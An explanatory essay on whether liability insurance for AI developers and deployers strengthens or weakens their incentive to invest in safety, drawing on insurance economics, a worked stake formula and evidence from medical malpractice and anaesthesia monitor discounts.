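# Does liability insurance for AI deployers strengthen or weaken the incentive to invest in safety?

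## How liability insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentive to take care

Liability insurance pays the damages and legal costs a policyholder owes to others it has harmed. A few insurers now sell policies written for artificial intelligence (AI). These might appeal to developers, which build and supply AI systems, and to deployers, such as hospitals or banks, which put them to use. Both can spend money on preventing harm, and they do so partly because they might have to pay the people they hurt. If an insurer will make that payment instead, a firm may spend less on safety. It may also spend more, because the insurer can base the premium on the firm's risk, inspect the firm, or refuse to cover it.

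The worry that insurance makes people careless is older than AI. At the start of the nineteenth century people would have thought liability insurance immoral, and the Soviet Union later banned it, as Shavell recounts in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000). American law still limits cover for punitive damages and for many intentional acts. Yet in 1990 insurers made about 93.5 per cent of tort payments (payments for civil wrongs) in the United States, or about $61 billion out of $65 billion. Any deterrent effect of lawsuits therefore now reaches most defendants through an insurer.

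### Who pays for the harm

If a firm injures a stranger, strict liability makes it pay damages however careful it was, while the negligence rule makes it pay only if it took less than what a court regards as due care. Under either rule, an uninsured firm pays from its own assets, so it has a reason to raise its care level, meaning the effort or money it puts into preventing harm while it carries on the activity. In Shavell's example, a precaution costs $1,000 and lowers the chance of a $100,000 harm from 10 to 7 per cent. It prevents $3,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying, and an uninsured firm that could pay for the harm will buy it.

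An insured firm pays a premium in advance. After an accident it pays the deductible, which is the first part of the loss, and the insurer pays the rest up to the cover limit. The insurer usually takes over the lawsuit too. The contract typically lets it run the defence and settle without the policyholder's consent, as Baker and Swedloff (2013) explain in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, though large organisations often keep control of their own defence. Most general policies also contain a clause, called an exclusion, that removes cover for harm the policyholder expected or intended.

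If Shavell's injurer has full cover at a fixed premium, the $1,000 precaution would save the insurer $3,000 and the injurer nothing, so the injurer has no financial reason to buy it. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else bears the cost of harm. The problem arises because the insurer lacks information about precautions. Arnott and Stiglitz point out that if an insurer learns only that an accident happened, it cannot make its payment depend on the precautions taken beforehand, and the policyholder will then normally take less care than society would want.

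### Shavell's result

*On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell 1982) compares what happens when insurers have information about injurers' care and when they don't. Shavell's 2000 article restates the answer with numerical examples. In the basic model, victims always sue, injurers are strictly liable and can pay in full, everyone dislikes risk, and competition keeps premiums no higher than expected losses.

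If an insurer can observe care, it can sell the injurer full cover and cut the premium by $3,000 for taking the $1,000 precaution. The injurer then takes the precaution, so care is ideal and nobody carries any financial risk. The outcome is the same if the insurer can check only after an accident, provided it can refuse to pay anyone who skipped the agreed precaution.

An insurer that cannot observe care has to leave part of the loss with the policyholder to give them a reason to be careful. In Shavell's example, full cover for a $100,000 loss would cost $10,000, because the insurer must assume that the policyholder will skip the precaution. Cover of $60,000 leaves the policyholder to bear the other $40,000. A $1,000 precaution that cuts the chance of an accident by three percentage points then saves the policyholder $1,200 on average, so it is worth taking. The insurer can therefore base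 the premium on the lower risk of 7 per cent and charge $4,200. Shavell calculates that a policyholder with $150,000 and a moderate dislike of risk is better off with the partial policy. But when policyholders can choose any amount of care, the usual result is partial cover and somewhat too little care.

Shavell still concludes that the state should not intervene in this market, since injurers want the cover and victims receive full compensation regardless. His conclusion is about welfare and is compatible with less safety, because he accepts that banning the insurance would make injurers more careful when insurers cannot observe their behaviour.

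His answer changes for an injurer that is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. The threat of a lawsuit deters such an injurer too little. Someone with $20,000 can lose only that amount, not the full $100,000, so the three-point cut in risk is worth only $600 to this person, who will probably refuse to spend $1,000 on it. Insurance also looks unattractive, because four-fifths of the $10,000 premium would cover harm that the person could not pay for anyway.

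Some people are "judgment-proof", meaning that their assets could not cover the harm they might cause. If the insurer can observe how much care they take, a law requiring them to buy full cover brings their care up to the ideal level, because the premium reflects the expected cost of all the harm, including the part they could not pay for themselves. If the insurer cannot observe care, the same law removes what little incentive they had, and forbidding insurance might do more for safety. Shavell concedes that some incentive would survive if premiums rose after claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that studies of environmental harm have since found evidence of the judgment-proof problem in practice.

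Compulsory cover also affects how much of a risky activity people undertake. An insurer may not know how attentively a tanker's crew keeps watch but still know how much oil the company ships. If it charges by the gallon, the company pays for the expected harm of each voyage and has a reason to make fewer voyages. Trout (2026) makes the same point about AI in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, arguing that crude premiums based on a firm's size and the scale of its deployment would not reward any particular precaution but would still make expansion more expensive.

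### What an insurer can do about care

The simplest tool is to leave some of the loss with the policyholder, as in Shavell's second case. Deductibles do this for small losses and cover limits for very large ones, while coinsurance leaves the policyholder with a percentage of every loss. Each reduces the policyholder's protection, and sometimes weakens their legal defence as well. American doctors typically carry virtually complete malpractice cover, although the theory implies that they should bear some of their losses. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, explains this partly by the fact that insurers defend claims in court and have less reason to fight them when doctors bear more of the loss.

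Insurers can set premiums in two ways. Experience rating bases a policyholder's premium on its own past claims. The insurer doesn't need to know how the policyholder behaves, but the method works poorly for rare events. A firm with a 2 per cent yearly chance of a serious loss has an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without one. Halving the risk raises that figure only to 90 per cent, so the insurer can learn little from a ten-year record without losses about which kind of firm it is covering. Risk-based pricing bases the premium on observed features or precautions, regardless of past claims. It can reward a precaution immediately, provided the insurer knows which precautions matter and can confirm that the firm has taken them.

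Insurers that cover pollution send engineers to inspect how a landfill's operator builds the site and disposes of waste, and to give instructions, according to a condensed article by Ben-Shahar and Logue published by the Cato Institute. An insurer can go further and make meeting a safety standard a condition of the policy. It can also refuse to insure a firm, which hurts the firm most when a law, a lender or a large customer requires insurance.

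After an accident, the insurer can contest the claim by invoking an exclusion or a condition the firm broke, or it can cancel the policy because the firm gave false answers when it applied. Checking every application in advance is expensive, so insurers tend to accept the answers and look closely only at the applications of firms that later claim. The prospect of this later check encourages firms to answer honestly, but it also gives an unscrupulous insurer a reason to ask vague questions. Ben-Shahar and Logue acknowledge this danger and would leave it to the courts.

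Insurers also pay for safety research. An insurer with thousands of policies in a city gains much more from learning how fires spread there than a single property owner does. The insurance industry developed many of the standards that later became fire codes, and some insurers lobby governments to impose such standards on everyone.

Insurers do not always use these tools. Baker and Swedloff summarise research by Tom Baker and Sean Griffith on the policies that protect directors and officers of listed American companies against shareholder lawsuits. Those insurers try to price by risk, but the differences in price are small relative to the sums at stake, and the insurers give no discounts for specific precautions. One insurance executive recalled sending detailed recommendations to a customer, who sent them back and did not want them in the company's files. Baker and Griffith's preferred explanation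 is that top managers buy this insurance with shareholders' money and would rather not have an insurer monitor them, so an insurer that insisted could lose the business.

### How much of the loss the policyholder feels

A formula can separate these effects. Let L be the size of the harm, A the firm's assets, K the cover limit (counted from the first dollar of loss) and D the deductible. Let t, between 0 and 1, be the premium pass-through, which is the share of any fall in the insurer's expected losses that the firm gets back as a lower premium. The firm's stake is the part of a possible loss that it bears itself.

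Stake without insurance = min(L, A)

Stake with insurance = D + t(min(K, L) − D) + min(A − D, max(L − K, 0))

"Min" takes the smaller of two numbers and "max" the larger. The insured stake is the sum of the deductible, the share of the insurer's payment that the firm bears through its premium, and any loss above the limit, which the firm pays until its assets run out. The formula assumes that the deductible is no larger than the loss, the limit or the firm's assets. A precaution's yearly value to the firm is the stake multiplied by the fall in the chance of the loss.

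In a hypothetical example, a precaution costs $60,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It saves society an expected $100,000 a year, so a firm ought to buy it. But the firm will do so only if it would bear more than $6 million of the loss itself.

| Firm's assets | Cover limit | Deductible | Pass-through (t) | Stake | Yearly saving | Buys the precaution? |
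|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | No cover | – | – | $10 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| $10 million | $10 million | None | 0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| $10 million | $10 million | None | 0.4 | $4 million | $40,000 | No |
| $10 million | $10 million | $2 million | 0.5 | $6 million | $60,000 | Breaks even |
| $2 million | No cover | – | – | $2 million | $20,000 | No |
| $2 million | $10 million | None | 0.7 | $7 million | $70,000 | Yes |

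Insurance can lower the large firm's stake or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. When assets are at least as large as the loss, the formula never gives more than L, and it gives exactly L only when the firm has no effective cover or when t equals 1, which is Shavell's case of an insurer that observes everything. So premiums and deductibles alone can at most restore the incentive that cover removes. They cannot make a solvent, well-informed firm more careful than it would have been without insurance.

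The small firm is different, because full cover raises its stake from $2 million to $7 million. But it has little reason to buy that cover voluntarily. At a 2 per cent risk, the fair premium is $200,000 a year, while the firm's expected loss without insurance is only $40,000. Someone else, such as a legislature or a customer, would probably have to require the policy.

Partial cover can also weaken the incentive to take care in a way that can't be seen from a single row of the table. Suppose the small firm has a $4 million limit, no deductible and a t of 0. It still forfeits all of its $2 million after a $10 million loss, as it would without insurance, but it now forfeits nothing after a $3 million loss. It therefore loses its reason to prevent the smaller accident, which is why Shavell thinks a ban on cover could sometimes make judgment-proof injurers more careful.

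In practice, the share of a loss that higher premiums pass back to the firm is hard to measure, and it depends on how long the increase lasts and whether the firm stays in business. A premium that rises for three years after a claim passes back only part of the loss, and a firm that closes in the meantime never pays the increase.

Some losses stay with the policyholder under any insurance contract. A lawsuit takes up managers' time, and a firm can lose its reputation and customers after an accident. Baker and Swedloff note that drivers with full liability cover still risk injuring themselves. If an accident would cause the large firm in the table another $2 million in uninsurable losses, the firm would break even on the precaution with full cover and a t of 0.4. These losses are probably larger when the victims are the firm's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere, than when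 they are strangers.

### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Regulation by insurance is the claim that insurers reduce harm, despite moral hazard, by pricing risk, inspecting customers and setting conditions on coverage. The law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue give its best-known defence in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argue that insurers have better information than courts and government agencies, and stronger reasons to use it. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its price and win customers from its rivals. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps more of it if there are fewer accidents.

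Ben-Shahar and Logue also discuss two effects that the stake formula leaves out. First, a firm may know what precautions it takes but not how much each one lowers its risk, while an insurer with data from thousands of claims can work that out. Second, insurers can encourage precautions that also benefit other people. Their example is Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars. It also deters thieves from taking other people's cars, so drivers buy too few of them, and insurers often give a 20 per cent discount to those who do. This example concerns theft cover, where the insurer gains directly from fewer thefts across all its policies. Ben-Shahar and Logue do not think that insurers always do better than government, and they warn that the profit motive is "not a panacea".

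Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that insurers seldom regulate well. They argue that most of what insurers do to encourage care merely limits the extra losses that insurance would otherwise cause. According to Trout's summary, the sceptics' evidence includes insurers that underpriced risks to gain market share, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. Neither side denies that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they disagree about how often.

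Much of the disagreement comes from whether insurance is compared with full cover or with no insurance. In the table, moving the large firm from full cover at t = 0 to a $2 million deductible and a t slightly above 0.5 leads it to buy the precaution. Supporters of insurers can cite this as an example of insurers regulating firms, while sceptics can reply that the firm would have bought the precaution without insurance. The comparison with no insurance is the right one for judging whether insurance makes firms safer, and Trout uses it too. By that comparison, insurers can improve safety mainly where firms cannot pay for the harm they might cause, where firms misjudge their own risks, and where no single firm has reason to produce safety knowledge.

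Even there, an insurer's interests can differ from the public's. It pays what its policyholder legally owes, which may be much less than the harm done, and it can save as much money by defending claims well as by preventing accidents. *The Dark Side of Insurance* raises the more general doubt that, although a single insurer gains in the short term when its customers have fewer accidents, the industry as a whole depends on having risks to insure.

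The same disagreement now exists about AI. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect insurers' prices to do little to make AI firms safer. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, accepts that the market will need help from public policy but is more hopeful about what the market could achieve with that help.

### Effects of liability and effects of insurance

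Much of the evidence cited in this debate is about whether accidents fall after a state makes it easier to sue, which shows the effect of liability rather than of insurance. Suppose, in another invented example, that a court ruling raises the damages for an accident from $5 million to $10 million. A firm with $10 million in assets has full cover with no deductible, and its premium falls by 40 per cent of any reduction in expected losses (t = 0.4). It can halve a 2 per cent risk of the accident for $30,000 a year. Before the ruling, the precaution would save the firm $20,000 a year, so it declines. Afterwards, the saving is $40,000, so it buys the precaution. A researcher would correctly report that liability made the firm more careful, but that finding would not show that insurance had weakened the firm's incentive. Without insurance, the precaution would have saved the firm $50,000 a year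 even under the old damages, and the firm would have bought it before the ruling.

A ruling that has no effect on care can also be misread, because the insurer may have absorbed the whole increase in liability, or the precaution may not exist.

Liability and insurance are also hard to separate because each leads to more of the other. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on a draft report on AI policy in California, argued that insurance is unlikely to work without liability, since a firm that owes nothing has nothing to insure. Insurance in turn creates liability in practice, because lawyers who work for a share of the winnings rarely sue defendants who cannot pay. A law that requires firms to buy insurance may therefore also expose them to more lawsuits.

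Comparing insured firms with uninsured ones is also unreliable. Firms that already care about prevention may seek out insurers that offer advice on it, and these firms would have fewer accidents anyway. Better evidence comes from places where the liability rule stayed the same but a feature of the insurance changed, such as who had to buy it, how large the deductible was, or how closely the premium followed the policyholder's conduct.

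## Medical malpractice insurance and the care doctors give

Malpractice insurance pays what a doctor owes to patients after negligent treatment. About 31 per cent of American doctors have been sued for malpractice at some point in their careers, and more than 70 per cent of those suits end without a payment (Courtemanche and Garuccio, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, 2026). Because doctors' cover is nearly complete and few awards exceed its limit, the stake formula reduces to t, the premium pass-through. A doctor whose premium does not depend on their own record therefore has a financial stake close to zero.

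Liability might still improve care, because insurance does not cover the time, stress and lost reputation of a lawsuit, and a doctor may also learn something about a mistake from the lawsuit.

Most of the research compares places or periods in which doctors face different levels of liability. The doctors are insured in all of them, so the research measures the effect of liability, not of insurance.

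### Liability pressure and the quality of care

The most thorough summary is *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), a review in the medical journal JAMA. It covers 37 studies from 1990 to 2019 that compared a measure of liability risk with a measure of the quality of care. The risk measures included malpractice premiums, the number and size of payments to patients, and tort reforms, which are state laws that make suing harder or less rewarding. Some studies appear in more than one row of the table.

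| Outcome | Studies | No sign that liability improved care | Some sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric care, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as complications and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Many of the positive results were fragile. One obstetric study found no significant association in 54 of its 56 statistical models, and another found none in 21 of 23. Lakdawalla and Seabury estimated that doubling a county's malpractice jury awards per person was associated with a 2 per cent fall in deaths from all causes. The reviewers thought this surprisingly large, since medical injuries cause only a small fraction of deaths. A study of emergency doctors found that patients rated them about 6.5 percentile points higher after someone had filed a claim against them,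 which at least suggests that a lawsuit can change how an insured doctor behaves.

Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, in its current form, was not associated with better hospital care. They could say little about care outside hospitals. In an editorial in the same issue, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, Sage and Underhill (2020) accepted the conclusion but pointed to a problem with many of the studies. In 21 of the 37, the measure of liability included the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance. Careless doctors attract claims, so liability may be high in places because care there is poor, which would hide any improvement that liability caused. Studies of changes in the law largely avoid this problem, but doctors often do not know their state's law, let alone that it has changed. Sage and Underhill suspected that including subtle legal changes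 had made the review more likely to find no effect.

The 2026 review by Courtemanche and Garuccio, which the Kentucky Hospital Association funded, concentrates on tort reforms and draws on more than 100 pieces of evidence. The most studied reform is a cap on noneconomic damages, which compensate for pain and suffering and similar losses. They conclude that these caps reduce doctors' malpractice risk and do not generally worsen patients' outcomes. However, among the better-designed studies of caps outside obstetrics, two results pointed to better outcomes, two pointed to worse ones, and the others showed no detectable change. In obstetrics, most studies found little effect, although Currie and MacLeod found that caps increased preventable complications in childbirth.

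Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a study may find no effect either because there is none or because its estimate is too imprecise to detect one. Imprecision is common in this field because researchers can compare at most fifty states, and only a few change their laws at any one time.

### Five states that capped damages

The main evidence that caps on noneconomic damages harm patients comes from *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022). It compares hospitals in five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with hospitals in 26 states that introduced no cap in those years. If complications rose more in the five states than in the others, the caps might be the reason.

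They counted complications with the Patient Safety Indicators, a federal agency's measures for detecting preventable harm from hospital billing records. These harms include objects that surgeons leave inside patients and bloodstream infections from catheters. In an early version of the paper, which Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed on the legal site Jotwell in 2015, preventable injuries rose by 10 to 15 per cent after the caps. Mello and colleagues counted significant increases in 62 of the 93 models of non-fatal injuries outside obstetrics, but 14 of the 18 models of deaths showed no significant effect.

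That difference may explain much of the conflict with earlier work, which often looked only at deaths. As Black told Relias Media, a publisher for hospital managers, "Hospitals make more mistakes, but they're not bad enough to kill you." The rise was also gradual, so a study that followed patients for only a year or two after a reform could have missed it. Needleman also points out in the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research's *CA Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (2022) that studies of rare complications may lack the statistical power to detect a change unless researchers pool enough patients and types of injury.

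There are also reasons to doubt that the caps caused the increase. Five states is a small sample, and Zabinski and Black concede that some other change in health care or regulation could have affected all of them. Complications that rarely lead to lawsuits, such as catheter infections, also increased. Black attributes this to a general relaxation of care, but a cause unrelated to lawsuits would also explain it. Black adds that doctors may have become more willing to attempt risky procedures. Mello and colleagues suggest that doctors who fear lawsuits may admit patients who hardly need hospital care. If doctors stop doing so after a reform, the remaining patients are sicker on average and suffer more complications, even if doctors are as careful as before.

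Mello and colleagues nevertheless found no obvious flaw in the study beyond its focus on a single type of reform. The study is a serious reason to doubt that caps are harmless, although it cannot outweigh the other research on its own. Even if the effect is real, it may have come more from hospitals than from doctors. The indicators measure what happens in hospitals, and hospitals bear more of the cost of their own claims than individual doctors do.

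### Defensive medicine and patients who cannot sue

Liability can also lead doctors to protect themselves from lawsuits in ways that don't help patients. Danzon (1991), in *Liability for Medical Malpractice*, defines defensive medicine as changes in practice that doctors make because of liability and whose costs exceed their benefits. A doctor may order an unnecessary scan, or may refuse to perform a risky operation that would have benefited the patient. Defensive medicine is hard to measure because most patients have health insurance and pay little for an extra test, so they and their doctors would choose some low-value care even without liability.

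Active-duty members of the American military cannot sue over treatment at a military hospital, but they can sue over treatment at a civilian one. Other patients can sue in either place. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared these groups and also studied what happened when military hospitals closed and service members moved to civilian hospitals, where they could sue. It found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5 per cent. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*, patients who could not sue received 22 per cent less diagnostic testing.

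Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients from the lower spending. Mello and colleagues list the study's results on deaths, readmissions, safety incidents and births, none of which showed that liability protected patients. The study is especially informative because it was the only one of the 37 to compare liability with no liability at all, although the NBER summary cautions that the results on health are not conclusive. Michael Frakes also co-wrote the JAMA review, so the study and the review are not wholly independent.

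The fall in testing shows that doctors pay attention to the threat of a lawsuit, but not that the threat makes patients safer. Danzon describes a review of 20,864 hospital records in California in 1974 that attributed 82 per cent of medical injuries to the adverse effects of treatment and only 15 per cent to incomplete diagnosis or treatment. More tests would have prevented few of those injuries, because patients needed more careful treatment. A firm or a hospital can likewise spend more on precautions after a rise in liability and still cause as much harm as before.

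Damage caps have had less consistent effects on the amount of care. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that caps reduced some heart procedures and antibiotic prescriptions. Evidence on diagnostic tests is mixed. Across all tort reforms, ten findings show a reduction in intensive obstetric procedures, ten show an increase and 30 show no clear effect. Two studies found that caps raised spending under Part B of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, perhaps because doctors who worry less about lawsuits feel freer to choose among treatments.

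### Changes in the standard of care

A cap changes how much a negligent doctor's insurer pays, but not what counts as negligence. Courts usually decide that by looking at what other doctors do. Many states once compared a doctor only with colleagues in the same area, and most of them later switched to a national standard. The switch raised the standard for doctors in places where care had been poor by national standards, and arguably lowered it where care had been good.

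Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, used this change to test whether doctors respond to what the law expects of them. About 16 states made the change during the study period. Their measures of quality included deaths in hospital from selected conditions, avoidable admissions, cancer screening and injuries to mothers in childbirth. Quality improved where the new rule demanded better care, but did not fall where it permitted worse care. They also examined damage caps and found no deterioration in quality.

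In a longer draft from 2015, Frakes and Jena explain why caps may be a poor test of whether liability works. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether caps reduce the number of lawsuits, so doctors may not have felt much change. And if the law requires doctors to do only what most of them already do, a smaller penalty will have little effect on the average doctor.

These doctors had insurance, and their premiums seldom depended on their own claims. If the law improved their care, it probably did so by clarifying what they had to do, or through the stress and embarrassment of a lawsuit. Liability can therefore affect fully insured people, at least when the law requires something specific that they are not yet doing.

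### Whether insurance is the reason for weak effects

Insurance might explain why more liability so rarely leads to better care, but liability may also have been a weak signal to begin with. Danzon's figures support the second explanation. Reviewers of 31,429 hospital records in New York in 1984 found negligent injuries in about 1 per cent of hospital stays, and only 6 per cent of those patients filed a claim. Engstrom puts the share who sue nearer to 2 per cent. Many patients who did file claims had no negligent injury that the reviewers could find.

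In California in the mid-1970s, at most one in ten victims of negligence filed a claim, and 40 per cent of claimants received compensation, so at most four in every 100 negligent injuries led to a payment. In New Jersey a few years later, the average payment was about $85,000 in 1987 dollars (Rolph 1991, *Merit Rating for Physicians' Malpractice Premiums*). If the California rate also held in New Jersey, a doctor without insurance would have expected to pay no more than about $3,400 in damages for each negligent injury. Full insurance could remove this financial incentive to take care, but the incentive was small compared with the harm.

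Mello and colleagues give both explanations and add two more. Doctors complain that they cannot predict what a court will regard as negligent. Some errors are also momentary lapses, which a person cannot decide to avoid however strong the incentive. None of the 37 studies can separate these causes from the effect of insurance, so a finding that liability has no effect is compatible with either severe moral hazard or almost none.

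### Whether the price reaches the individual doctor

If insurers could identify careless doctors, they could restore some of the incentive by charging them more. Phelps (1978), *Experience Rating in Medical Malpractice Insurance*, uses data on about 8,000 doctors in Los Angeles, who faced 575 lawsuits a year over four years. Patients sued 46 of them four or more times. Phelps calculated that if every doctor had run the same risk, the expected number sued in each of four consecutive years would have been only 0.21. If 2,000 of the doctors worked in high-risk specialties, it would have been about four.

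The comparison makes the gap look much larger than it is, because a doctor can face several lawsuits in one year. Allowing for that raises the expected number from 0.21 to about 2 if all doctors faced the same risk, and from four to roughly 20 if some worked in high-risk specialties. Forty-six is still more than chance would produce.

Rolph had better data, from an insurer that covered about 70 per cent of New Jersey's doctors. The insurer sorted them into classes by specialty and type of surgery, with annual premiums from $4,000 to $42,000. In eight of the eleven classes he examined, claims clustered on particular doctors more than chance would explain. Among orthopaedic surgeons, each surgeon in the highest-risk quarter could expect at least 1.3 paid claims in five years, while each in the lowest-risk quarter could expect no more than 0.04.

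Rolph then worked out what the insurer would charge under experience rating, which he calls merit rating, if it based each premium on the doctor's paid claims over the previous five years. The last column of the table adds a rough calculation from his figures. It takes the extra premium a doctor would pay for having one claim instead of none, multiplies it by five years, and divides it by the average payment in that class.

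| Specialty | Standard premium | No paid claims | One | Two | Share of an average payment that the doctor would bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk practice, such as paediatrics without surgery | $6,000 | −10% | +55% | +119% | 0.29 |
| Anaesthesia and urology | $19,000 | −15% | +14% | +44% | 0.41 |
| Orthopaedic surgery | $35,000 | −27% | −2% | +23% | 0.50 |
| Neurosurgery | $42,000 | −49% | +16% | +81% | 0.83 |

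The shares in the last column are estimates of t under a scheme that Rolph designed but the insurer did not use. They exclude interest and legal costs, and the figure for neurosurgery is based on only 19 doctors. Still, they suggest that experience rating could have given doctors a substantial stake. An anaesthetist with a clean record would have paid $16,000 instead of $19,000, while a dermatologist who performed major surgery and had two paid claims would have paid $24,000 instead of $13,000.

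Rolph thought the scheme would be only a modest deterrent, because past claims are a poor guide to future ones. Most doctors have no paid claims in five years, including many with a high underlying risk. Only about 0.5 per cent of doctors would have faced a surcharge above 100 per cent, and they accounted for less than 2 per cent of paid claims. Insurers' actual surcharges were milder still. Rolph cites research by Frank Sloan and colleagues, who found that most surcharge programmes affected fewer than 1 per cent of doctors and at most doubled their premiums. Insurers usually set the surcharge by judgement rather than calculating it from the doctor's expected claims.

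Insurers instead set premiums mainly by specialty and location. According to the American College of Surgeons (2022), surgeons' premiums depend largely on where they practise, because insurers base rates on all the claims in an area. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Understanding medical malpractice insurance* describes experiments with rating doctors individually, which failed because each doctor's claims varied too much over short periods.

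Experience rating can also be unfair. Ellis, Gallup and McGuire (1990) studied claims in New York and calculated that experience rating would impose large penalties and charge different premiums to doctors with identical risks, because some had been unlucky. A doctor may also have many claims because of long hours or difficult patients. Sloan and colleagues found more claims against doctors who worked longer hours and against those with board certification, a mark of advanced training. Insurers in New Jersey could not adjust for these differences in workload and patients because they did not collect data on the number or type of patients a doctor treated. Waiting for a claim to settle can take years, but when one insurer based surcharges on open lawsuits, doctors objected to paying more for suits that ended without a payment.

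Some insurers have used risk-based pricing instead, giving anaesthetists discounts for safer practice.

### Premiums and costs across the market

Premiums also respond less than expected to market-wide costs. Black, Traczynski and Udalova (2022), in *How Do Insurers Price Medical Malpractice Insurance?*, compared premiums for internists, general surgeons and obstetricians in most American states from 1990 to 2017 with insurers' direct costs, meaning payments to patients plus the expense of defending claims. Allowing for delays of up to four years, they estimated an elasticity of about 0.4, so a 10 per cent rise in costs went with a rise of only about 4 per cent in premiums. They would have expected an elasticity close to 1 in a competitive market.

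This elasticity compares percentages, while t is a share of each dollar. If premiums were one and a half times direct costs, for instance, an elasticity of 0.4 would mean that a $1 change in costs moved premiums by 60 cents. More importantly, the elasticity describes the whole market rather than an individual doctor. Suppose 1,000 doctors pay the same rate and one of them prevents a $100,000 claim. If the insurer passes on 60 per cent of the saving, it cuts everyone's premiums by $60. The careful doctor gains the same $60 as the other 999, so that doctor's t is 0.0006.

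Black and colleagues also found that, in states with damage caps, premiums were about 50 per cent higher relative to costs. In the states that introduced caps in the early 2000s, this gap lasted for at least a decade, so insurers there seem to have kept much of what they saved. If caps did make care worse in those states, lower premiums probably weren't the reason.

Even a higher premium may not reduce a doctor's income. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Who Pays the Incidence of High Malpractice Premiums* (2007), doctors in a large national sample of group practices kept their net incomes when premiums rose. They appeared to do so by raising prices and providing more of their profitable services. This held even when premiums rose for reasons specific to the practice, which suggests that a surcharge might have affected these doctors less than its size implied.

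### Supervision, refusal and the role of hospitals

Defenders of malpractice insurers reply that insurers surcharge risky doctors, advise them on avoiding claims, supervise those with poor records and monitor those who adopt new procedures. Insurers occasionally refuse cover, and a doctor whom no insurer will accept loses access to most hospitals and in some states cannot practise. On this view, a cap on damages may harm patients because it gives insurers less reason to monitor doctors. Defenders also argue that state-run pools, which cover risky doctors at subsidised prices, protect people who should leave the profession.

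Rolph's figures show that insurers have used these tools, but seldom. In 1986 he and his colleagues surveyed insurers owned by doctors, which resemble mutual insurers, the kind owned by their policyholders. Rolph reports that these insurers used such measures more than other companies did. Of those that replied, 87 per cent restricted what some doctors could do, 42 per cent required further training and 36 per cent arranged supervision, but these measures affected fewer than 1 per cent of policyholders. Only four of 31 insurers used deductibles, and just one made doctors pay a percentage of each loss.

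Losing the right to practise is a severe penalty, and even a rare penalty can influence people who never receive it, as speeding tickets do. Rolph accepts this possibility but notes that it is hard to measure. The evidence supports the claim that insurers sometimes restrain doctors with unusually bad records, but it gives little reason to think that they make the ordinary doctor more careful.

Hospitals, which would also deploy much medical AI, face more claims than any single doctor, so their records are more stable and insurers can learn more from them. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation estimates that insurers usually base no more than 25 per cent of a hospital's premium on its own claims, but many hospitals also insure themselves and so pay for their claims directly. Hospitals can also change staffing, equipment and routines that no individual doctor controls. For these reasons, Mello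 and colleagues favour making hospitals, not individual doctors, primarily liable for malpractice on their premises. Sage and Underhill point out that most American doctors already work for hospitals or large groups, and they expect liability to improve quality more when it falls on these organisations.

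## Premium discounts for safer anaesthesia in Massachusetts

Malpractice insurers seldom based a doctor's premium on that doctor's own claims, but from 1987 a Massachusetts insurer charged anaesthetists less if they used two particular monitors.

The insurer was the Medical Malpractice Joint Underwriting Association (JUA). The state legislature created it in 1975 because several insurers had left Massachusetts and doctors still needed cover (Beagan, Condon and colleagues, 2010, *Medical Malpractice Insurance in the Massachusetts Market 2008*). Anaesthetists were expensive to insure. In the early 1980s they made up only 3 per cent of insured American doctors but accounted for 11 per cent of the money paid for patients' injuries (Cheney, 1999, *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*). The JUA gave them a risk rating of 5, so they paid five times as much as doctors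 in the lowest-risk group.

### What the monitors detect

A pulse oximeter clips onto a patient's finger and measures how much oxygen the blood carries. A capnograph measures the carbon dioxide in the patient's exhaled breath.

Capnographs and oximeters both help to catch a simple and often fatal mistake: putting the breathing tube into the oesophagus, which leads to the stomach, instead of the windpipe. Hallinan (2005) explained in the Wall Street Journal article *Anesthesiologists Now Offer Model of How to Improve Safety, Lower Premiums* that doctors often noticed the mistake only when the patient turned blue, and by then it was usually too late. A capnograph reveals the mistake within a few breaths, because gas from the stomach contains little carbon dioxide. An oximeter reacts later, once the blood is short of oxygen, but it also detects low oxygen from other causes.

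*Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (Ward, 1986) reported on 432 lawsuits. In 29 of them, a patient died or suffered brain damage because nobody noticed a misplaced tube. In 18 of those 29 cases, someone had listened to both sides of the patient's chest, a standard check, and still missed the error, so more diligence with the old methods would not have saved those patients.

### Insurers' files and the profession's standards

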